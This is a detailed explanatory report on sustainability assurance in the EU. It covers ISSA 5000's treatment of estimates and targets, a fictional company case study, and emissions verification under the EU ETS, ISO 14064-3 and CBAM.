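Dropping the move to reasonable assurance would save companies fees and staff time, but assurers would lose a large amount of future work. Yet Accountancy Europe (2025), which represents the accountancy profession, did not argue for reasonable assurance when it wrote to CEAOB in June 2025, after the removal had been proposed. It asked for ISSA 5000 as the common standard and for a public consultation, and accepted that simpler reporting standards would mean less assurance work.

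The profession's commercial interest is easier to see in another request in the same letter. Accountancy Europe wanted the guidelines to set out principles for assurers rather than prescribe procedures. Principles let assurers decide how much work to do and bill for, whereas a company that thinks its assurer asks for too much would probably prefer a list of procedures. There is also a good professional reason for principles, because a bank and a cement maker are likely to make different errors, and an assurer who works through the same list at both could miss the important ones.

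Users of the reports had the most to gain from reasonable assurance, but they are a large and scattered group and put up only weak resistance to dropping it.

### The position in late 2026

The revised ESRS entered into force on 10 November 2026, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*. Companies must use them from the 2027 financial year and may use them for 2026. Assurance providers check sustainability reports against these standards, so several of the Commission's changes also alter what counts as a misstatement.

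The clearest case is the disclosure of anticipated financial effects, such as the expected cost of flood damage to a factory. The Commission accepted that these figures usually involve estimates, and a company may update them in the light of new information without having made an "error". If a company expects €40 million of damage and raises this to €90 million after a new flood survey, the first figure was not an error unless the company already had an adequate survey and ignored it. Financial accounting draws the same line between a changed estimate and an error. The assurer will have to find out what the company knew and when, and so will anyone who judges the assurer's work by counting later corrections.

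The Commission also gave companies more discretion. They can choose between two ways to decide which operations to include in their greenhouse gas emissions, although BDO's *EC adopts delegated acts on revised ESRSs and on voluntary standard* cautions that other parts of the ESRS may restrict the choice. They have more freedom over whether to consider particular locations when they assess materiality. Fair presentation now explicitly applies to the statement as a whole rather than to each datapoint. These changes should reduce disputes between companies and assurers, partly because assurers have fewer grounds to object.

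The limited assurance standard is less advanced. In 2025 the Commission redirected CEAOB towards targeted guidelines, but early in 2026 it asked the committee to return to adapting ISSA 5000, with advice due by 30 September. According to Accountancy Europe's *Audit policy update* (2026), the EU additions could cover double materiality, fair presentation, the Taxonomy and digital tags. CEAOB could also propose leaving out parts of ISSA 5000 that conflict with EU law or don't apply in the EU. The Commission stressed that assurance should not create unnecessary burdens.

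On 12 November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on draft standards based on CEAOB's advice. Companies, assurers, investors and others can respond until 18 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards*, 2026). After that, the Commission has less than six months to adopt the final version. It described staying with limited assurance as a way to keep the requirement "proportionate" (quoted in Sustainability Online, *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards*, 2026).

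This standard matters more now that the EU no longer plans to move to reasonable assurance, because it could narrow the range of effort that counts as limited assurance. The directive requires it to cover planning, risk assessment, responses to risks and the types of conclusion. If the Commission follows ISSA 5000 closely, assurers will still have to decide case by case how much work to do. A more detailed standard would make engagements easier to compare, but assurers might treat its minimum requirements as sufficient.

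### A step that depended on a later decision

The Commission would have had to assess the feasibility of reasonable assurance, adopt a standard and set a starting date before any company had to obtain it. None of this had to happen before 2028. When the EU turned to cutting costs in 2025, nobody was relying on reasonable assurance yet and its supporters had no official finding to cite, but companies could already describe what limited assurance was costing them.

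A fixed starting date, which some other jurisdictions have written into law, might have made the step-up harder to remove, but it would not have guaranteed that the step-up survived. The legislators exempted smaller listed companies even though those companies had a fixed date for their first reports, and they cancelled a set of industry-specific reporting standards that the Commission had been due to start adopting by June 2026. A completed feasibility assessment could also have helped protect the step-up. If the Commission had found reasonable assurance workable, the legislators would have had to weigh that finding against the cost, but they removed the requirement before the assessment was due.

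## How ISSA 5000 treats estimates and targets

The EU is adapting ISSA 5000 for its own limited assurance standard, and many countries outside the EU have adopted it. ISSA 5000 will therefore largely determine how assurers handle estimates and future plans.

The standard covers all sustainability information, whether or not the law requires a company to report it or have it assured. This includes greenhouse gas emissions, according to the IAASB's fact sheet *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000*. The board plans to withdraw ISAE 3410, the separate standard for emissions, when ISSA 5000 takes effect.

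ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, although assurers may use it earlier. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first period is 2027, and the assurance report will come out in 2028. ACCA, a global accountancy body, therefore warns that assurers have little practical experience of applying the standard to estimates and forward-looking information.

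Twenty-four jurisdictions had adopted the standard by September 2026. Malaysia was an early adopter, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants approved the standard in March 2025 with the IAASB's start date unchanged. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published a British version in November 2025 for voluntary use. *Looking forward to ISSA (UK) 5000* (Lumsdon-Taylor, 2025) reports that the council has signalled that this version will become part of the UK's future assurance regime. Adoption gives a country a method for assurance but doesn't by itself require any company to buy assurance.

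Assurers need not be accountants, but they must follow the international ethics code for accountants, including its independence rules, and belong to a firm that applies the international quality management standard. Other professions may follow their own rules if an appropriate authority has determined that these are at least as demanding, and the assurance report must name that authority (paragraph 190(d)). The engagement leader needs training in assurance and enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion (paragraph 33). The leader can bring in a climate scientist or an engineer, but remains responsible for the conclusion.

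### Before the work starts

An assurer may accept an engagement only if certain preconditions hold (paragraphs 75–80). Management must have a reasonable basis for what it reports, and the subject must be one that people can measure or evaluate consistently. The assurer must expect to obtain the necessary evidence. The engagement must also be "useful and not misleading" to the report's users.

These conditions are no easier to meet for limited assurance. A subject or set of criteria that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance (A192, A201). The assurer needs the same access to evidence at both levels, because it must investigate further if it finds any sign of a material misstatement (A206L). People often defend limited assurance as the right level for information that is still immature. Under ISSA 5000, they can argue that it is cheaper because it requires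 less testing, but a lower level of assurance doesn't make a disclosure suitable if its criteria are so vague that two competent people would reach different answers.

Under the guidance, limited assurance may not be enough in some engagements, because a wrong conclusion could have such serious consequences for users that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them (A211L).

For forward-looking information, the assurer considers whether the criteria cover the basis for the company's assumptions, the uncertainty in them and the method for deriving the published statement from them (A335). The assurer also considers whether a company that reports a highly uncertain figure has to explain how uncertain it is (A336(c)).

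A company's choice of what to have assured can mislead readers. If it includes the targets it has met and leaves out the ones it has missed, the scope of the engagement may be inappropriate (A216), and the assurer may have to refuse the work.

### Materiality and risk

The assurer next considers how large an error must be to matter to users. For a number, it can set this threshold as a percentage of the reported figure (A303). It then sets a lower working threshold, called performance materiality, because errors too small to matter separately can matter together (paragraph 100). For example, if an error of 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide would be material, the assurer might plan its tests around 7,000 tonnes. Under criteria that require double materiality, the assurer ordinarily uses the lower of the financial and impact thresholds (A306).

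Nobody can say today by how many tonnes a target for 2030 is wrong, so the assurer has to focus mainly on the wording. Relevant factors include whether the tone of a description is misleading, and how far an error would affect the company's apparent progress towards an announced goal (A300).

The thresholds are the same at both levels of assurance, but the risk assessment differs. Only reasonable assurance requires the assurer to assess the risk for each claim ("assertion") within a disclosure (paragraph 122).

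When a company reports its emissions from purchased electricity, an assurer working at the limited level considers how the whole figure might be materially wrong. At the reasonable level, the assurer rates the risk separately for the claims that the figure includes every site, that the renewable electricity behind it existed, and that the arithmetic is right, then designs tests to match. If the company has left out three small factories, the total may still look plausible next to last year's, but an assurer who has to test completeness as a separate claim is more likely to notice the omission.

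At the reasonable level, the assurer must always treat the possibility that managers override the company's controls as a serious fraud risk, and must test the adjustments management made while preparing the report (paragraphs 123R and 150R). The limited level has no equivalent rule, although the assurer must still respond to any fraud it suspects.

### The rules for estimates and forward-looking information

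The main requirements are in paragraph 146, which has separate versions for limited assurance (146L) and reasonable assurance (146R). Each version covers both estimates and forward-looking information.

| What the assurer examines | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| How the company chooses methods, assumptions and data | Must understand this (117(c)) | Must understand this (117(c)) |
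| Whether the company applied the criteria properly | Must evaluate (146L) | Must evaluate (146R) |
| Methods | Must evaluate whether they are appropriate and consistently applied | Must evaluate them when testing management's work or developing its own figure |
| Assumptions and data | Not named in 146L | Must evaluate them when testing management's work or developing its own figure |
| Changes since the previous year | Must evaluate | Must evaluate when testing management's work |
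| Signs of management bias | Must evaluate (179) | Must evaluate (179) |
| Management's written statement that its significant assumptions are appropriate | Must request (165(d)) | Must request (165(d)) |

The two versions differ most on assumptions. In a limited engagement, paragraph 146L directs the assurer to the company's formula, but a company can put an unrealistic number into a sound formula. The assurer must still ask management to confirm in writing that the significant assumptions are appropriate, and must weigh that statement against the other evidence if the matter is material (paragraph 167). If the criteria require reasonable assumptions, the assurer must also consider whether the company complied. None of this directly requires the assurer to test the assumptions.

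For reasonable assurance, the assurer must do at least one of three things: test how management arrived at the figure, develop its own figure or range, or use evidence from events up to the date of the assurance report. The last option works well for some estimates. If a company estimated its December electricity use and the bill arrives in February, the assurer can compare the two. For a target several years away, no event before the report date can settle whether the company was right. The assurer can still develop its own range for future emissions, but only from other forecasts.

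#### Management bias

Paragraph 179 requires the assurer to consider whether management's judgments point to bias "even if they are individually reasonable". An assurer who checks each judgment separately could miss such bias. Suppose a company estimates its emissions by multiplying three inputs, each 5 percent below the middle of its reasonable range. No single input looks wrong, but together they lower the estimate by 14 percent.

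Bias in management's judgments counts as fraud if management intended to mislead. The assurer will rarely have direct evidence of intent, so it has to look at the pattern of those judgments. If management is honestly uncertain, some of them should make the company look worse.

### ABC plc's electricity emissions

*A case study* (2026), by ACCA and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ), applies these rules to ABC plc, a fictional multinational that makes hygiene, nutrition and household products. It leaves out the preconditions and the final conclusion. Its procedures are illustrations, so a real assurer might do more or less.

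The estimate concerns ABC's Scope 2 emissions, which come from generating the electricity, heat, cooling and steam that ABC buys from other companies. There are two ways to calculate them. The location-based method uses the local grid's average emissions and gives 1.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity that ABC has contracted to buy and gives only 0.20 million tonnes, because 80 percent of ABC's electricity comes from renewable sources.

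Companies often support a market-based emissions figure with certificates, each representing a certain amount of renewable generation. In 2024 ABC stopped using one type, renewable electricity certificates, and this raised its reported emissions by 15 percent. It also extrapolated some of the year's data and may buy its remaining certificates too late to support the year's figure.

| Risk | Limited assurance | Added for reasonable assurance |
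|---|---|---|
| The change in certificates distorts the trend | Ask for the reasons; compare emission factors with known ranges | Test management's methods, assumptions and data; read board minutes and internal papers on the decision |
| The extrapolation is wrong | Ask how ABC did it; consider whether the method is suitable and consistent; look at trends in energy use | Assess the supplier data behind it; recalculate the estimate; compare assumptions with outside sources; test controls |
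| ABC bought certificates late | Ask about timing and completeness; check that ABC discloses any delay | Compare with earlier years; test controls over purchases |
| Management is biased | Question management; compare ABC's renewable energy claims with those of similar companies | Check a sample of invoices or meter logs; rework the model; challenge the assumptions |
| ABC explains the uncertainty badly | Check that the explanation is clear and prominent | Check that it covers all relevant events and is detailed enough for the size of the uncertainty |

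Invoices and meter logs appear only in the right-hand column. In the limited engagement, the assurer relies mainly on questions, internal papers and comparisons. If ABC had counted the same certificates twice, the assurer might find out only if an employee mentioned it or the total looked odd.

An assurer can still learn a lot from comparisons. If the 20 percent of ABC's electricity that isn't renewable had the same emissions as the grid average, the market-based figure would be about 0.25 million tonnes, a quarter more than ABC reports. ABC's figure could be right if it buys renewable electricity mainly in countries with dirty grids, or if its other suppliers are cleaner than average. In a limited engagement, the assurer would ask management about the gap and then consider whether the answer called for more work. In a reasonable engagement, it would also need evidence that the answer was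 true.

The fictional assurer first considers whether the 15 percent rise is mainly a presentation issue that makes the two years hard to compare. It decides to look further because renewable electricity is so prominent in ABC's report that users could misread the trend. It then checks ABC's approach against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of emissions accounting rules, and considers whether ABC needs to explain the change better.

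ACCA and CA ANZ attribute the rise to a change in methodology. A real assurer should probably question that. If a company applies the same rules but buys fewer certificates, its method hasn't changed, and the increase belongs in the trend.

### ABC plc's net-zero target

ABC has also committed to eliminating all emissions from its own operations by 2030. These emissions were 2.10 million tonnes in 2016. The target covers Scope 1 emissions, which come directly from sources such as the company's own boilers and vehicles, and Scope 2 emissions. ABC plans to meet the target through renewable electricity, energy efficiency and electrification. Investors and regulators rely on the target, so the assurer sets a low tolerance for misstatement in it.

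Some of the information the assurer checks is about the past. For limited assurance, the assurer considers whether ABC clearly describes its base year, boundaries and method of measuring emissions, and learns how ABC collected the 2016 data. For reasonable assurance, the assurer also traces selected figures to their sources.

The description of the measurement method matters a great deal for ABC because the case study doesn't specify which of the two Scope 2 figures counts towards the target. If emissions fell in a straight line from 2016 to zero in 2030, ABC would have 0.90 million tonnes left in 2024. Its location-based Scope 2 emissions alone are well above that, which puts it behind that path. With the market-based figure, it is ahead unless its Scope 1 emissions exceed 0.70 million tonnes. An assurer who gets ABC to state clearly which figure it uses helps users a good deal, and this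 takes less work than many other procedures.

ABC should also make clear whether it is committing to net zero or to the stricter target of eliminating all emissions. A company can usually claim net zero while it still has some emissions, if it pays to remove an equal amount from the atmosphere.

Other checks concern present facts. ABC might describe an action as committed when the board has only discussed it. For limited assurance, the assurer reads the report to see whether it separates completed actions from planned ones and whether it overstates progress. For reasonable assurance, the assurer also inspects internal approvals and contracts, which are ordinary evidence but which an outsider could rarely get.

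Assumptions about the future are harder to check. In the limited engagement, the assurer asks management about them and considers whether they seem reasonable given ABC's operations and past emissions. This goes a little further than the wording of paragraph 146L. In the reasonable engagement, the assurer examines the models behind the plan, recalculates parts of the emissions pathway and develops its own expected range for the reductions.

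The fictional assurer finds that parts of the plan depend on uncertain technological progress and on investments that ABC has yet to approve. It therefore challenges management to explain these dependencies more clearly, but ABC can keep the target.

### A well-prepared target can still fail

An assurer doesn't have to obtain evidence or conclude on whether a company will achieve its objectives (A452, as ACCA and CA ANZ summarise it). Assurance on ABC's target covers how ABC prepared and disclosed it. If ABC misses the target in 2030, that doesn't necessarily mean the assurer's 2024 conclusion was wrong.

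This limit is hard to avoid because nobody has evidence of what will happen in 2030. An assurer could estimate the chance of success, but that estimate would itself be a forecast, and users would have to decide how much to trust it.

The remaining assurance is useful if the main doubt is about the company's plan. A company that announced a target without a plan would struggle to show the assurer a reasonable basis for it. The assurer can also catch a wrong baseline or an investment that the board never approved. These are common ways for a target to mislead people, and all of them are visible today.

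When a disclosure is a target or a strategy, ISSA 5000's guidance says the assurer may concentrate on whether it exists, whether management intends to pursue it, or whether there is a reasonable basis for it (A244). The third is by far the most demanding, but the guidance presents the three as alternatives, so the assurer may concentrate on a much weaker one.

ISSA 5000 makes a similar distinction between forecasts and projections (A242). The assurer considers whether a forecast's assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the information, but considers only whether a projection's hypothetical assumptions are consistent with the purpose of the information. Suppose ABC stated that its Scope 2 emissions would be zero in 2030 if every grid it used were carbon-free by then. The statement would be correct even if carbon-free grids were very unlikely by that date. A company with a doubtful plan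 therefore has a reason to present it as a projection, and a hurried reader may overlook the condition.

Two companies may have the same target but different chances of reaching it, say 80 percent and 20 percent. Both can receive clean conclusions if they describe their assumptions and uncertainties honestly. A user who wants to know which company is more likely to succeed still has to read the disclosures and judge the plans. Assurance makes this easier because the user can put more trust in each company's description of its plan.

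If a disclosure follows the criteria but is still misleading, the assurer must discuss the matter with management and, depending on the result, decide whether to mention it in the assurance report (paragraph 184).

Once 2030 is over, an assurer can check whether ABC's emissions for that year reached zero. But if ABC moved its base year or narrowed the target in 2028, it could appear to succeed without meeting the original target. The duty to evaluate changes from the previous year, which also applies to limited assurance, may therefore be one of the most useful protections for users of long-term targets.

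### What users expect

The expectation gap is the difference between what users think assurance provides and what it is designed to provide. ACCA and CA ANZ expect it to be especially large for estimates and forward-looking information. Their example is a reader who sees a net-zero target for 2050 in an assured report and concludes that the company will reach it.

They offer no data on how many readers make this mistake. The experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues used a disclosure about water use, so it can't show how people interpret assured targets. The mistake is easy to imagine, though, because most assured figures are about the past, and a clean conclusion on those is about whether the number is right. A reader has to know that a clean conclusion on a target is about something different.

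Under ISSA 5000, assurers judging materiality may assume that users have reasonable knowledge of the subject and understand the uncertainties in measuring it (A297). Assurers have to assume something about readers, and they can't plan for the least attentive one. But if many users lack that knowledge or understanding, an overconfident sentence about a target could mislead them even though the assurer reasonably judged that an informed reader would discount it.

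The profession's explanations of limited assurance don't always help. ACCA and CA ANZ fairly reject the idea that it provides no meaningful confidence, but they add that limited and reasonable assurance differ in the depth of testing and "not in the credibility of the conclusion". That is hard to reconcile with the warning in every limited assurance report that the level of assurance is substantially lower. Accountancy bodies also have an interest in describing the gap as a misunderstanding by users, because the other explanation is that users want something the profession doesn't sell.

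### Inherent-limitations paragraphs

The standard's main tool for narrowing the gap is a section of the assurance report headed "Inherent Limitations in Preparing the Sustainability Information". The assurer must include it when there are significant limits on how well anyone can measure or evaluate the subject, including limits that affect forward-looking information (paragraph 190(g)). This section is separate from any emphasis of matter.

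Such a section can't make up for poor disclosure by the company. If ABC failed to explain that its target depended on unapproved investments, a general caution about the future would not fix the omission, and the assurer would have to consider whether it was a material misstatement. ACCA and CA ANZ say that under the guidance, the criteria themselves may also be unsuitable if companies can report uncertain information without disclosures that help users understand the uncertainty (A494).

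The section is more helpful when it is specific. "ABC's target depends on investments that its board has not yet approved" gives the reader something to act on, whereas "Forward-looking information is uncertain" is true of every target. Nearly all of the Dutch emphasis of matter paragraphs used standard wording, which suggests that assurers will tend towards general statements here too. General statements are quicker to write and harder to criticise afterwards, and they avoid an argument with the client.

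Readers may also never reach the section. The conclusion must come first in the assurance report, followed directly by the basis for it, so the explanation that nobody has checked whether the company will meet its target can appear well below the sentence that most people read. The standard allows a partial solution, because the conclusion must, "when appropriate", give the context in which to read it (paragraph 190(c)(ix)). For a company like ABC, an assurer could use this to say in the conclusion that it covers the preparation of the 2030 target and not the likelihood that ABC will achieve it.

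## Emissions verification in the EU carbon market

The EU dropped reasonable assurance for sustainability reports before any company had to obtain it. However, it requires that level of assurance every year for the emissions of thousands of power stations and factories in the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), its carbon market.

Each allowance in the EU carbon market lets a plant emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, and the EU limits how many allowances exist. After each year, the plant's operator must surrender an allowance for every tonne the plant emitted. *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* (Silva, 2026) explains that operators get some allowances free, in line with the emissions of the most efficient 10 percent of plants making the same product, and have to buy the rest. Auctions of allowances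 raised €43.2 billion in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026).

The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a statistical annex to its yearly report on the market, counts 8,704 plants ("installations") in 2024. Together they emitted 1.03 billion tonnes. Airlines and shipping companies also take part.

### A method approved in advance

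Before a plant reports its emissions, its operator needs a permit and a monitoring plan. The plan lists the plant's emission sources and describes how the operator will measure or calculate the emissions from each. The competent authority, the public body that runs the system locally, must approve the plan. In a guide for operators, the European Commission (2022) states the aim of the whole procedure as "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported".

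Operators often calculate emissions from the fuel they burn instead of measuring the gas in the chimney. Suppose a power station burns natural gas with an energy content of 7,130 terajoules in a year. Each terajoule releases about 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the station reports 400,000 tonnes. The monitoring plan would specify which meter supplies the 7,130 figure and where the 56.1 figure comes from.

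Approving the plan in advance settles most arguments about method before the year's figures exist. The verifier (EU law's term for the assurer in this system) mainly has to check whether the operator followed the plan, not decide which permitted method would have been best. But a bad plan produces a bad figure even if everyone follows it. A verifier who finds that the operator is breaking the EU's monitoring rules must therefore report it, even if the authority approved the plan.

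### Who may verify

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), which the European Commission has amended several times, sets the rules for verifiers. A verification firm needs accreditation from a national accreditation body, which checks that the firm is competent to verify particular kinds of activity. The firm must be independent of both the operator and the competent authority. Before it accepts a plant, it must confirm that the work falls within its accreditation, that it has people with the right knowledge, and that it has allowed enough time.

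The operator hires the verifier, which raises a worry about cheap and hasty work. One rule partly addresses this by requiring the contract to let the verifier charge for extra time if the plant proves more complicated than expected or if errors turn up. The verifier therefore doesn't have to investigate problems at its own expense.

In 2024, 23 countries reported a total of 94 accredited verifiers for installations, and a verifier accredited in one country can work in others. Authorities and accreditation bodies in five countries reported 50 breaches of the rules by verifiers. One verifier was under suspension, and two had the scope of their accreditation cut. Croatia and Finland accounted for 40 of the 50 breaches, according to the European Commission. It seems more likely that countries differ in how hard they look for breaches or in what they record than that verifiers in those two countries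 are worse.

### From the gas meter to the verification report

The verifier starts with a strategic analysis to learn how the plant works and how large and complicated the task will be. It checks that it has the latest approved monitoring plan and that the operator has told the authority about any changes. It then analyses inherent risk and control risk, as in other assurance engagements, and uses the results to plan its tests of the controls and its samples of the data.

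The verifier then has to trace the data from its original source to the reported total, which at the power station would mean from the meter readings to the 400,000 tonnes. The European Commission requires detailed testing that includes recalculation, reconciliation and comparison with outside sources.

The gas supplier's invoices are an especially good outside source because the supplier wants to be paid for all the gas it delivers. If the station's meter reads 5 percent too low and shows 7,130 terajoules, the invoices will show about 7,505.

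The verifier also looks for odd trends. If the station's emissions fell by a tenth while its electricity output stayed the same, the operator would have to explain why and back this up with evidence.

Some checks resemble double-entry bookkeeping. When one plant pipes carbon dioxide to another and both measure the amount, the verifier considers whether the uncertainty of the two measuring systems can explain any difference between their figures.

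If a meter fails and the operator can't get approval for a substitute method in time, the verifier must check that the operator's approach doesn't underestimate emissions. This deliberately favors high estimates over low ones, whereas accountants usually want estimates to lean in neither direction. The lean makes sense here because otherwise an operator could gain if a meter failed during the busiest weeks.

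The verifier must visit the site unless the authority approves an exception. During the visit, it can watch the measuring devices in use, interview staff and look for emission sources missing from the plan. If the operator forgot to include a backup boiler in the plan, the verifier would have difficulty discovering it from a spreadsheet based on that plan.

When the verification work is finished, a reviewer who took no part in it examines the whole file and considers whether the evidence supports a conclusion with reasonable assurance. The verifier can issue its report only after this review. The authority can also ask to see the file.

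### The 5 and 2 percent limits

In the EU ETS, the regulation sets the threshold for a material error as a share of the plant's total reported emissions, whereas ISSA 5000 leaves assurers to set their own.

| Category | Yearly emissions (tonnes) | Installations in 2024 | Materiality level | Equivalent in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 50,000 | 6,186 | 5% | Under 2,500 |
| B | 50,000 to 500,000 | 1,951 | 5% | 2,500 to 25,000 |
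| C | Over 500,000 | 567 | 2% | Over 10,000 |

The limit is 5 percent for the power station that reports 400,000 tonnes and 2 percent for a steelworks that reports 1,000,000 tonnes, which comes to 20,000 tonnes in each case.

An allowance cost about €74 at the start of April 2026, according to the EU Carbon Market Digest. At that price, an error of 20,000 tonnes is worth €1.48 million at either plant. Free allowances don't change this. If the power station received 300,000 of them and understated its emissions by 20,000 tonnes, it would buy 80,000 allowances instead of 100,000 and save the same amount.

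The value changes with the market price. ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026) reports that prices fell by 29 percent over three months in early 2026, and RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, describes a recovery over the summer. At the average 2024 auction price of about €65 an allowance, calculated from Commission figures, the same error would be worth €1.3 million.

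The limit drops from 5 percent of reported emissions to 2 percent above 500,000 tonnes. A plant that reports 490,000 tonnes therefore has a limit of 24,500 tonnes, while one that reports 510,000 has a limit of 10,200. At a very large site, such as a power station that emits 10 million tonnes, the 2 percent limit still leaves room for an error of 200,000 tonnes, worth nearly €15 million.

An operator must correct every misstatement the verifier points out, even those below the 5 percent limit. If it doesn't, the verifier adds the uncorrected errors together and compares the total with the limit. Three errors of 8,000 tonnes in the same direction would exceed the power station's limit of 20,000 tonnes. The verifier can also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances, for example if someone altered the meter readings on purpose.

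The limit matters more for undetected errors, because the verifier designs its samples around the limit. Tests that can reliably detect an error of 20,000 tonnes may miss one of 12,000 tonnes.

Verified emissions can also differ from real emissions because of measurement uncertainty, which the regulation doesn't count as a misstatement if the monitoring rules permit it. Suppose the power station's approved meter may be off by 2 percent, or 8,000 tonnes. The true figure could then differ from the reported one by that amount plus an undetected error of up to 20,000 tonnes, or 7 percent in total. Over thousands of plants, random measurement errors should largely cancel out, but a tendency to understate would not.

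### When a report fails

A verifier must choose between four statements:

- The report is satisfactory.
- The report contains material misstatements that the operator hasn't corrected.
- The verifier couldn't obtain enough evidence because the scope of its work was too limited.
- The operator departed from its permit or monitoring plan in ways that leave too much unclear for a conclusion at the reasonable level.

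A report can be verified as satisfactory only if it is free from material misstatement. The list of possible verification opinions has no equivalent of the qualified conclusion. This suits the carbon market because the operator has to surrender a definite number of allowances, and an emissions total verified except for the boilers would not provide one.

If a plant has no satisfactory report by the deadline, the competent authority makes its own conservative estimate of the emissions under the EU's monitoring rules. The operator must then surrender allowances for that estimate, which is probably too high, so it has a strong reason to fix problems while the verifier is still at work. An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. Nine countries imposed this penalty on 31 installations in 2024.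 Eight countries can imprison people for breaking the system's rules.

### How often authorities reject verified reports

Authorities check reports again after verification. For 2024, 25 of the 30 participating countries and territories said they had checked every installation's report for completeness and internal consistency. Detailed analysis varied far more, covering 5 percent of reports in Sweden, 27 percent in Germany and all of them in 14 places, including Poland and the Netherlands.

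According to the European Commission, 37 verified reports from installations were rejected, 14 for non-compliance and 23 for other reasons. That is about 0.4 percent of reports, if each of the 8,704 installations submitted one.

France accounted for 30 of the 37 rejections, although it analysed only 30 percent of its reports in detail. Of the 14 jurisdictions that analysed every report in detail, 12 rejected none. It seems unlikely that bad reports are so concentrated in France. Other authorities may instead ask operators for corrected reports without formally rejecting the originals. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how many verified reports contain errors.

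*Technical information* also doesn't say how many reports operators corrected during verification, or by how many tonnes. The CSRD's clean conclusions similarly don't show how many errors assurers got companies to correct before publication. In the carbon market, authorities could find out the number and size of corrections, because verifiers must record every misstatement that the operator corrected and show those records on request.

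Even those records would cover only the errors that verifiers found. Without repeat checks by a second team or independent measurements, the case for the EU ETS as a model rests mostly on the design of its checks. That design is demanding and has been used at a large scale for years, but this doesn't establish an error rate.

### Verification and validation in ISO 14064-3

Many assurers who aren't accountants check greenhouse gas statements under the international standard ISO 14064-3, which distinguishes verification from validation. Verification evaluates whether a statement about historical data is materially correct and meets the criteria. Validation evaluates whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind a statement about the outcome of future activities are reasonable.

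A company might plan to capture methane from a landfill and expect to avoid 50,000 tonnes of emissions a year. A validator can examine that forecast before the project starts, and a verifier can check how much methane the equipment captured after it has run for a year. As with ABC plc's net-zero target, a result of only 30,000 tonnes wouldn't necessarily mean that the validator's conclusion was wrong.

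The ISO standard applies levels of assurance only to historical information, so a validator doesn't give "reasonable assurance" on a forecast. ISSA 5000, by contrast, allows a single conclusion to cover both last year's emissions and a target for 2030. ISO's separate terms make the difference between historical information and forecasts easier to see, although a casual reader may well think that "validated" means "confirmed".

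Verifiers in the EU ETS deal almost entirely with the past, but in one case they have to check a forecast. Some plants must carry out the recommendations of energy audits to keep their full free allocation. They are exempt from any recommendation that would take more than three years to pay for itself, and the payback time depends on future energy prices and savings. If the audit doesn't specify the payback time, the verifier checks whether the information behind the calculation is valid and whether the operator applied the method correctly. This is in effect a small validation, and it doesn't require the verifier to predict energy prices.

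### What makes reasonable assurance attainable

The report covers a physical quantity. The power station burned a certain amount of gas, and several records of that amount exist, some of them outside the operator's control. The approved plan sets out how to convert the amount into tonnes of emissions, in a way that two competent people should be able to repeat. Without a recorded physical quantity and a repeatable calculation, a verifier couldn't gather enough evidence for a positive conclusion, however long it stayed at the plant.

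A numerical limit is less essential. Assurers of financial statements work without one set by law, and some companies buy reasonable assurance on selected sustainability figures using a threshold the assurer sets. The 5 and 2 percent levels are useful because they make engagements comparable. Two verifiers can still disagree about how many invoices to sample, but they are looking for errors of the same size, and an operator can't seek out a verifier with a more generous threshold.

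The public authority approves the method in advance, so the operator cannot wait until the end of the year and pick whichever one gives the lowest figure. The authority can also later reject a report that the verifier accepted. A verifier who knows that the authority may ask for the file has more reason to do the work properly.

At €74 an allowance, the power station's operator would pay €29.6 million a year if it had to buy allowances for all its emissions, so it would gain a lot from understating them. Sums this large also make it easy to justify spending on good meters, accredited verifiers and site visits. Each tonne an operator leaves out of its report means that a government or another company sells one fewer allowance. An error in a sustainability report doesn't deprive anyone of a payment in this way, which is partly why the EU's legislators were able to remove reasonable assurance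 from the CSRD to save costs.

Verification in the EU ETS may also be simplified. In July 2026, the European Commission proposed revising the ETS directive, and the title of an Estonian government file on the plans mentions simpler monitoring, reporting and verification.

### Why Scope 3 emissions are harder

Scope 3 emissions are also physical quantities, but they arise elsewhere in the value chain, so the reporting company usually cannot meter them. It often estimates them by multiplying its spending on a material by an average emission factor.

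A hypothetical machinery maker spends €50 million a year on steel. One database gives an invented factor of 0.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro and another gives 1.2, so the company's steel accounts for either 40,000 or 60,000 tonnes. The 20,000-tonne gap equals the power station's error limit, but here it is half of the lower figure. If the criteria permit both databases, neither figure is a misstatement. If steel prices rise by 10 percent while the company buys the same amount, its reported emissions also rise by 10 percent unless somebody adjusts the factor.

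An assurer could give reasonable assurance on such a figure in a narrow sense. It could match the €50 million to the accounts, confirm the factor, check the multiplication and conclude that the company had applied its stated method properly. The reader would have good reason to trust the calculation but would still know little about how much carbon dioxide the steel mills had emitted.

Better evidence is at the suppliers' mills, which the machinery maker's assurer usually has no right to visit. No authority approves the machinery maker's method in advance or sets a maximum percentage error, and the company doesn't have to surrender an allowance for each tonne of emissions. Some company-level disclosure laws outside the EU require assurance on emissions, but they don't give the assurer access to a supplier's meter readings.

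Part of this difficulty comes from the surrounding rules and could change. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a carbon price on certain imports, including steel. From 2026, importers that use actual values for the emissions embedded in their goods must have those values verified, under rules the European Commission designed to be consistent with those of the EU ETS. For a European machinery maker, a foreign steel supplier's emissions fall under Scope 3. Under CBAM, some of those emissions are calculated by a prescribed method, checked by a trained verifier and used to set a payment.

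CBAM covers only part of the value chain. For iron and steel, it initially covers direct emissions but not those from the electricity that mills use, according to Silva. The Commission has proposed that from 2028 it also cover 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, such as washing machines.

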